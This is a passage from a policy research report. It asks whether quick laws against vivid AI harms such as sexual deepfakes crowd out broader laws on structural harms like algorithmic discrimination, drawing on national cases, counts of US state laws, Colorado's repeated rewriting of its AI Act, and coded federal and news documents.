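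The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote in December 2024. Negotiators then added it to the spending bill that Congress had to pass before Christmas to keep the government open. Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the spending bill for its length, and the shorter version that replaced it omitted the deepfake provisions. In this case the deadline kept a popular measure against a vivid harm from passing, because leaders saved time by removing everything that was not essential. The Senate passed the bill again in February 2025, the House approved it in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May.

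Digital rights groups warned that people would abuse the removal duty to have lawful images taken down, since a platform with 48 hours to decide has good reason to delete an image before checking the complaint. Another weakness is that the duty covers little of the trade in sexual deepfakes. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, map 11 categories of technology behind these images, from training data and nudification apps to search engines, app stores and payment processors. When Reddit closed its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members moved to a site dedicated to such images. The removal duty applies at the last stage, after an image exists. A law drafted around the victim's experience can therefore miss the structural part of a vivid harm.

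Congress has passed no general AI law. The closest it came to one with rules on biased decisions was the American Privacy Rights Act, a privacy bill. Its drafters removed the section on discrimination by algorithms before a House committee cancelled its vote on the bill in June 2024. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act that month, but it passed nearly a year later, so it can't have displaced the privacy bill.

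The main general proposal since then would have reduced AI regulation. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, six weeks after Trump signed the Take It Down Act. Senators evidently had time for a broad argument about AI, but no particular answer had a majority.

### Drafts, parties and companies

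South Korea differed from the other three in at least three ways that could explain why it passed a general law.

| Country | State of the general law | Who controlled the legislature | Position of industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 19 bills merged into one, after four years of debate | The opposition, with support from the president's party | Stood to gain public support from the same Act |
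| United Kingdom | No published draft | The government, by a wide margin | Wary, and ministers wanted its investment |
| Australia | Ten principles, but no bill | The government in the lower house only | Business groups preferred existing laws |
| United States | Competing bills | Republicans in both houses from January 2025 | Wanted light federal rules in place of state ones |

The existence of a ready draft fits the pattern best. Members first tabled a Korean AI bill in July 2020, so most of the arguments were over by the time the deepfake scandal broke, which is consistent with Kingdon's theory. But the draft had been available for years and lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended in May 2024, so something else must have changed. The new Assembly wanted to pass it, and both main parties had sponsored versions.

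Control of the legislature explains less than one might expect. Britain's government could have passed almost any AI bill it liked but chose not to write one, while South Korea legislated even though its president and Assembly were in open conflict. That conflict may even have helped. President Yoon vetoed the opposition's controversial bills, so the laws that passed were ones both sides could accept. On the day the deepfake law passed, the Assembly approved 70 bipartisan bills, and several that Yoon had vetoed failed in a second vote, according to Daum's *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024).

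Industry pressure probably mattered most in the other three countries. The deepfake laws cost technology companies little, and Meta, Snap and TikTok all backed the Take It Down Act. A general law with duties on hiring or credit software would cost many firms money every year. South Korea reduced industry opposition by putting research money and help for small firms into the same Act and by keeping the penalties low. Its example may be harder to copy than it looks, because a government that wanted strict duties would have less to offer companies in return.

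### Why four countries are too few

All four countries passed a deepfake law, so comparing them can't show whether such laws make general AI laws less likely. Researchers would also need countries without a deepfake law, such as Japan, which passed a general AI law in May 2025 without having a national law specifically on sexual deepfakes. Japan fits the theory that deepfake laws displace general ones, but its AI law has no penalties and its government wanted to promote the industry anyway.

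Chance could also produce this result. If deepfake laws had no effect and each country had a one in three chance of passing a general AI law in these years, exactly one of the four would pass one about 40% of the time, making that the most likely outcome.

The four cases aren't independent, either. British and Australian ministers were both under American pressure, and Korean legislators could borrow from the EU's AI Act. South Korea also differs from the others on all three conditions in the table, so we can't tell from a single success which of them mattered, or whether the cause was something the table leaves out.

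Korea's case refutes the strict claim that a quick law on a vivid harm always keeps a general one from passing. The weaker claim, that it makes a general law somewhat less likely, could still be true. The order of events within each country is better evidence on the weaker claim than the final tally. In Britain and the United States, the general bill was in trouble before the deepfake law passed. In Australia, the deepfake law came first, and the guardrails failed more than a year later, mostly for reasons related to economic growth.

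Australia will soon provide a cleaner comparison than any of these. The same ministers have promised both safety standards for frontier models and a framework for automated decisions, but only the standards now have a vivid event behind them. If both reach Parliament in 2027, the breach will have done little to hold back the framework. If only the standards do, blaming the breach will still require evidence that the framework was on course before September 2026.

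## Counting what AI laws and policy documents cover

American states pass many more AI laws than national parliaments do, so they offer a much larger sample than four countries. Several organisations count these laws, and researchers have classified federal documents, news articles and official reports by the harms they mention. Each had to decide what counts as an AI law and how much discussion of a harm counts as covering it, and these decisions change the results a good deal.

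### State laws in 2025

According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a review by a company that tracks bills for its clients, states had enacted 136 AI-related laws out of 1,136 bills by 21 November 2025. Nearly half of the laws restricted deepfakes.

| What the law does | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | 48% |
| Puts duties on companies that make or use AI | 26 | 19% |
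| Sets no duties, for example by creating a study group | 26 | 19% |
| Regulates only the government's own use of AI | 19 | 14% |

The share of AI laws that deal with deepfakes depends on which laws are counted. MultiState's total includes laws on self-driving cars, facial recognition and spending on AI education. Without the 26 laws that set no duties, deepfake laws would make up 59% of the rest. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives a total of 159 AI laws for the whole of 2025, as counted by the technology policy centre Brennen directs at New York University. The same 65 deepfake laws would be 41% of that total. By any of these measures, deepfakes were by far the most common subject.

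MultiState found about a dozen bills that would have put broad duties on businesses that use AI, and none of the bills on algorithmic discrimination became law. Virginia's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. Texas banned the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a difference in outcomes between groups is not enough to prove that intent. The ban therefore leaves out most biased hiring software, because its makers rarely intend the bias.

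The failure of twelve discrimination bills is weaker evidence of legislators' reluctance than it looks, because most bills fail. About 12% of the AI bills introduced in 2025 became law. If each of the twelve had that chance, all of them would fail about 22% of the time. To show that legislators were especially reluctant to pass such bills, researchers would need several years of failures or evidence about why each bill failed.

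Some structural laws did pass, but each covered one industry or practice. California banned pricing software that uses competitors' private data, and New York made it illegal to help landlords coordinate rents through an algorithm. A tenant cannot see that software has raised the rent, so this harm is structural by the four checks. Maryland, Nebraska and Texas limited the use of AI to refuse medical treatment on an insurer's behalf. Those refusals are closer to the borderline, because each affects a particular patient on a particular date, even if the patient never learns the software's role.

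### Chatbots and data centres in 2026

According to Brennen, states had enacted 109 more AI laws by 1 July 2026, 14 of them on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, personal conversations with users. Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025. Most of the new ones build on those two, which require companies to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to deal with risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

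Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) give a lower count in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. They list twelve states, including California and New York, whose laws predate 2026, so at most ten of the laws are from that year. Brennen's count of 14 is probably higher because it includes laws he describes as "similar".

These laws mostly address a vivid harm, the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. A few provisions go beyond this. California's 2025 law requires operators to remind minors every three hours to take a break, which mildly limits a design that keeps people talking. A California bill still pending in July would have required companies to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it.

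Legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and fewer than 14% had become law by July, close to the 12% rate for all AI bills the year before. Chatbot laws therefore seem to have multiplied mainly because so many legislators wanted to propose one, and less because the bills passed easily. Similarly, mass shootings increased the number of gun bills more reliably than the number of laws tightening restrictions.

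States also enacted 28 laws on data centres in the same six months, twice as many as on chatbots. Rising electricity bills are a structural harm, so these laws are some of the clearest evidence against the claim that lawmakers neglect such harms. For 15 years, state laws on data centres had done little except grant tax breaks. Many of the new laws give states more control. Oklahoma requires electricity companies to charge large customers for the costs of serving them, including any that remain if they leave. Alabama's regulator will review big supply contracts, Idaho limited where data centres can buy water, and Washington and Maine cut back tax breaks.

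The number of data centre laws had hardly changed from 27 a year earlier, but their content had, so a researcher who counted only subjects would have missed the shift. Not every state followed. In 2026, Colorado's legislature rejected both of its data centre bills, one to regulate the sites and the other to give them a tax exemption.

A smaller group of laws concerns catastrophes that have not happened. In 2025 California and New York required developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and in 2026 Illinois legislators passed a similar bill that also requires yearly outside audits. Democrats have led on these laws, while both parties have passed laws on chatbots and data centres.

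### How Colorado's discrimination law shrank

In 2024, Colorado passed the most ambitious state law on biased decisions, requiring companies that develop or use AI in areas such as hiring, housing and lending to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its sponsors drew on ideas like those in the EU AI Act, and no scandal seems to have prompted it. According to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), legislators introduced the bill on 10 April and the House passed it on 8 May, the last day of the session. So a broad structural law passed within four weeks, against a deadline. The legislature also passed two deepfake laws that year, so neither subject crowded out the other.

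Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law "with reservations". He warned that its compliance rules were complex and needed refinement before they took effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend the law in the 2025 session failed, and legislators returned to it in a special session that August. They introduced a bill on 25 August and passed it the next day, moving the start to 30 June 2026.

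That short bill shows how easily a count can go wrong. It was titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", and CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), an analysis of Colorado's record based on a tracker of state AI bills, lists it as a law requiring disclosure and impact assessments. But the official summary of the enacted version, reproduced in Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), mentions only the new date. A database that relied on the title would count the bill as a new protection, although it only postponed an existing one.

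In March 2026 a working group convened by Polis, with members from consumer groups, hospitals and large technology companies, unanimously proposed a replacement for the 2024 law. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and gave it final approval on 12 May, a day before the session ended. The House voted 57 to 6 for it, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

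Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mostly about information. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when software helps to make an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a review by a person. These rights help someone who already suspects a mistake, but they do much less about bias across many applicants, because no company has to look for it.

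Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the 2024 version was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to wider worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own duties for high-risk AI. One government's delay may have made the next government's easier to defend.

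In the same 2026 session, Colorado passed a law protecting minors who use chatbots, while Governor Polis vetoed a ban on using surveillance data to set prices and wages, according to Vivek (2026) in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. Polis's objections to business regulation explain this apparent preference for a vivid harm over two structural ones better than competition for the legislature's time does. The discrimination law was in trouble before anyone introduced the chatbot bill, and Polis had already vetoed a ban on rent-setting software in 2025.

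The retreat may continue. The attorney general is writing rules for the new law, which applies from 1 January 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce has asked for at least twelve more months after the rules are final (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules.

### Breadth and depth in federal documents

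*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly federal documents treat harms, which counts of laws by subject don't measure. It covered 684 documents from the AGORA database with activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These include bills that never passed as well as laws, executive orders and agency documents, so the collection mainly shows what officials paid attention to.

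A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document on 24 risks. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, and 2 means it gives the risk a few sentences at most, with no specific measures against it. A score of 3, or "good coverage", means it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. The researchers then calculated two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention it, and depth is the share of those mentions that reach good coverage. For example, 38 documents mention toxic content, a breadth of 6%, and 17 of those 38 reach good coverage, a depth of 45%.

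| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 | 39% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
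| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 | 0% |

The last four rows support the critics. They total 111 mentions, of which 10 (9%) reach good coverage. Officials who mention toxic content are about five times as likely to propose something specific about it as officials who mention the topics in these rows. Federal lawmakers barely discuss lost jobs or concentrated power.

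Discrimination does not fit this pattern. More than twice as many documents mention it as mention toxic content, and the two are covered in about the same depth. Hung and colleagues observe that officials write more specific measures for risks that match an established legal category, and less specific ones where harms are indirect or cumulative or nobody is clearly responsible. Those last features are close to the definition of a structural harm. Discrimination by software is structural too, but drafters can borrow from decades of civil rights law. They have no comparable body of law to draw on when AI makes an occupation less valuable.

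The categories do not divide cleanly into vivid and structural harms. The taxonomy behind the scores puts child abuse material under toxic content, but humiliating or sexual images of a particular person under fraud and manipulation. The count of 38 documents therefore understates how much attention deepfakes received. Security flaws are even harder to place, because they become vivid only when someone uses them to break in.

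Some of the numbers are also fragile, and one additional thorough document on concentrated power would nearly double that row's depth. Biden's 36-page order counts the same as a narrow bill. The project that produced the scores compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents before using a model to score the whole collection, and Hung and colleagues recommend more extensive checks. Scoring errors could easily move a risk from 45% to 40%, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between 45% and 9%.

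### What the press and state committees discuss

Lawmakers might neglect slow harms because the press does. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines press coverage using 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that each reported at least one harm or risk of AI. The researchers labelled 1,060 articles by hand and had a language model, GPT-4o, label the rest.

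About a quarter of the articles covered economic risks such as lost jobs, and 13% covered discrimination. Only 8% covered the researchers' category of content safety, which includes sexual fakes, child abuse material and violent content. So over these three years the press did not concentrate on the most vivid harms, though only about 2% of articles covered environmental damage.

The method has gaps. Political deception, which includes some deepfakes, is in a different category and appeared in 18.5% of articles. GPT-4o was so poor at recognising concentrated power that the researchers left that topic out of the results. They could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the selected articles, partly because of paywalls. An average over three years also hides short surges in coverage. A legislature might ignore steady coverage of job losses but react to a week of front pages about an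 incident at a school.

State AI committees are a useful comparison because they wrote their reports without an emergency. *Regulating AI*, the study of 18 such reports, used the same list of 24 risks as Hung and colleagues. The table shows all three sources, but the percentages are comparable only within a column, because the committee reports are long and any mention of a risk counts.

| Harm | News articles | Committee reports | Federal documents |
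|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 61% | 13% |
| Jobs and inequality | 25% (all economic risks) | 44% | 5% |
| Toxic or unsafe content | 8% | 27% | 6% |
| Environmental harm | 2% | 16% | 6% |
| Concentrated power | Not measured | 16% | 3% |

Journalists, state committees and federal officials all mentioned discrimination more often than toxic content. State laws reverse that order, with 65 on deepfakes in 2025 and none imposing broad duties on discrimination. The preference for vivid harms therefore seems to arise mostly when legislators turn concerns into law, since people often raise structural harms before then. The comparison is rough because laws, unlike mentions, usually cost somebody money, but that difference may explain much of the preference.

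The committees mentioned structural harms often, so the counts do not show the individual framing that *Regulating AI* identified in its reading of their reports. On bias, for example, the committees recommended assessing the risks of each model, but did not ask what to do when no better data exists or when the bias comes from long-standing inequality in policing, finance or housing.

The committees felt some urgency. New Jersey's committee warned that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay", but it was referring to adopting AI, not regulating it. The people the committees listened to may also have influenced them. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Vivid catastrophes also received little attention, and none of the 18 reports mentioned the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with those of humans.

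### Rival explanations

CAID's analysis of Colorado's bills gives four reasons why some passed. They addressed well-defined harms with identifiable victims, extended existing laws, had sponsors from both parties and did not provoke strong industry opposition. Colorado enacted three deepfake laws, while its bills on pricing algorithms failed repeatedly. The deepfake bills had all four advantages, so one state's record can't show which of them mattered. Three bills to use AI for detecting wildfires also failed, despite strong public support, because they cost money. Wildfires are a vivid harm, but that was not enough for these bills to pass.

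Existing law probably accounts for some of the imbalance. AGORA leaves out general laws that never mention AI, and Hung and colleagues point out that finance and health care, which get little AI-specific coverage, are already heavily regulated. An employer who discriminates with software can break the same civil rights law as one who does so in person. The 2026 Colorado law relies on existing civil rights law and sets out how developers and users share the blame in discrimination lawsuits. Legislators may have seen a gap in the law on fake nudes but not on biased hiring. This explanation is weaker for job losses, since few existing laws address shrinking occupations.

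Short laws are easier to write, which also favours deepfake bans. Of the 136 laws of 2025, 81% put no duties on private companies, and a law that only punishes misuse needs no standards, audits or new agency. If ease of writing were the main reason deepfake bans pass, short structural rules should pass about as readily. Some have passed, including at least six laws in 2026 that limited health insurers' use of AI, and limits in Connecticut and Nebraska on software that adjusts prices. Colorado's replacement law also kept the original's short duties to give notice and dropped its long ones. But Colorado's governor vetoed short, simple bills on pricing algorithms, so a simple text is not enough when an industry objects.

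Cross-party agreement predicts success better than vividness does in the 2026 laws. Of the 14 chatbot laws, states under full Democratic control passed six and states under full Republican control passed eight. Both parties' states passed laws on data centres and insurers too, which deal with slower harms. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), an account of an industry association's yearly survey, also describes bipartisan interest in AI. But agreement depends partly on the kind of harm. Few politicians want to defend a chatbot that encourages self-harm, whereas the parties disagree about what discrimination is. The share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties hardly changed, at 32% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, so agreement on subjects spread more than cooperation on bills did.

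The last rival explanation is federal pressure. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order listed subjects that the federal government should leave to the states, including child safety and data centre infrastructure. State laws changed most in those two areas in 2026. Brennen thinks both would have attracted attention anyway, but that the order may have made them safer choices for state lawmakers.

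This order can't explain the deepfake laws of 2025 or the failure of that year's discrimination bills, because both came before it, but it may help explain why discrimination bills did not recover. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in a new proposal, two months after the state had replaced the ban. The overall effect on state laws is less clear. By July, 29 states had passed AI laws, down from 39 a year earlier, but the total number of laws fell only from 121 to 109, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described states as increasingly regulating AI. Neither party control nor the amount of broadband money at stake distinguished the states that legislated from those that did not.

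The order's exemptions are more useful than its threats for the question about vivid harms. The order exempted one mostly vivid subject and one structural subject, data centres, and states passed laws on both. Without the data centre exemption, the laws of 2026 might have leaned further towards vivid harms for reasons unrelated to deadlines or scandals.

### Coding the missing variable

None of these datasets records whether lawmakers worked against a deadline. The trackers list dates, and Hung and colleagues report gaps of up to 664 days between a proposal and its enactment, but a short gap doesn't show that there was a deadline, because a bill can also pass quickly when it has broad support. Researchers would have to add a variable for deadlines, along with several others for factors that could be mistaken for them.

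| What to record | How to code it |
|---|---|
| Harm | The four checks, applied by people who don't know when the law passed |
| Deadline | Days left before the session ends, an election takes place or an earlier law starts to apply |
| Event | Whether news coverage of the harm jumped in the months before the bill |
| Preparation | Whether an earlier version of the text existed |
| Length | Number of words, and whether the rule needs standards or a new agency |
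| Opposition | Whether industry groups testified or lobbied against it |
| Effect | Whether the provision creates, narrows, delays or removes a protection |

Researchers should count provisions rather than whole laws. Giving the EU's 2026 amendment a single code would hide either the ban or the delay. The Colorado case shows why researchers also need to record each provision's effect.

| Colorado law | First reading to final vote | Deadline | Effect on protection from biased decisions |
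|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 days | Last day of the session | Created broad duties |
| August 2025 | 1 day | Duties due in five months | Delayed them |
| May 2026 | 11 days | One day left in the session, and duties due in seven weeks | Replaced them with narrower ones |

All three passed quickly and concerned a structural harm, and apparently none followed a scandal. A dataset without the effect column would count them all as evidence that hurried legislators care about discrimination. With the effect column, they suggest that the kind of deadline matters. The end of a session helped produce a broad structural law, but the law's approaching start date gave opponents a reason to postpone and then shrink it. The EU's high-risk duties followed the same pattern between 2023 and 2026.

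The dataset must also include the bills that failed. A list of enacted laws can show that half were about deepfakes, but not whether deepfake bills passed more often than others in the last week of a session. Comparing those rates requires all 1,136 bills of 2025, sorted by subject and by the date each one passed or failed.

Many legislatures pass most of their bills in the final weeks, so comparing late laws with early ones would reveal little about the effect of deadlines. A better test would compare states whose sessions end at different times after the same national scandal.

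If structural provisions made up 30% of the laws that pass with time to spare and 20% of those that pass in a rush, researchers would need about 290 laws in each group to detect the difference reliably, or roughly four years of state legislation at the 2025 rate. Separating the effect of a scandal from that of a deadline would take several times as many, though including failed bills would help.

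Human coders would also have to agree with one another. The people who classified the gun laws frequently disagreed, and AI laws are often less clear. A language model could do much of the sorting, but researchers should first test it against several hundred hand-coded provisions. The test should include Colorado's August 2025 bill, because a model given only its title will misclassify it.
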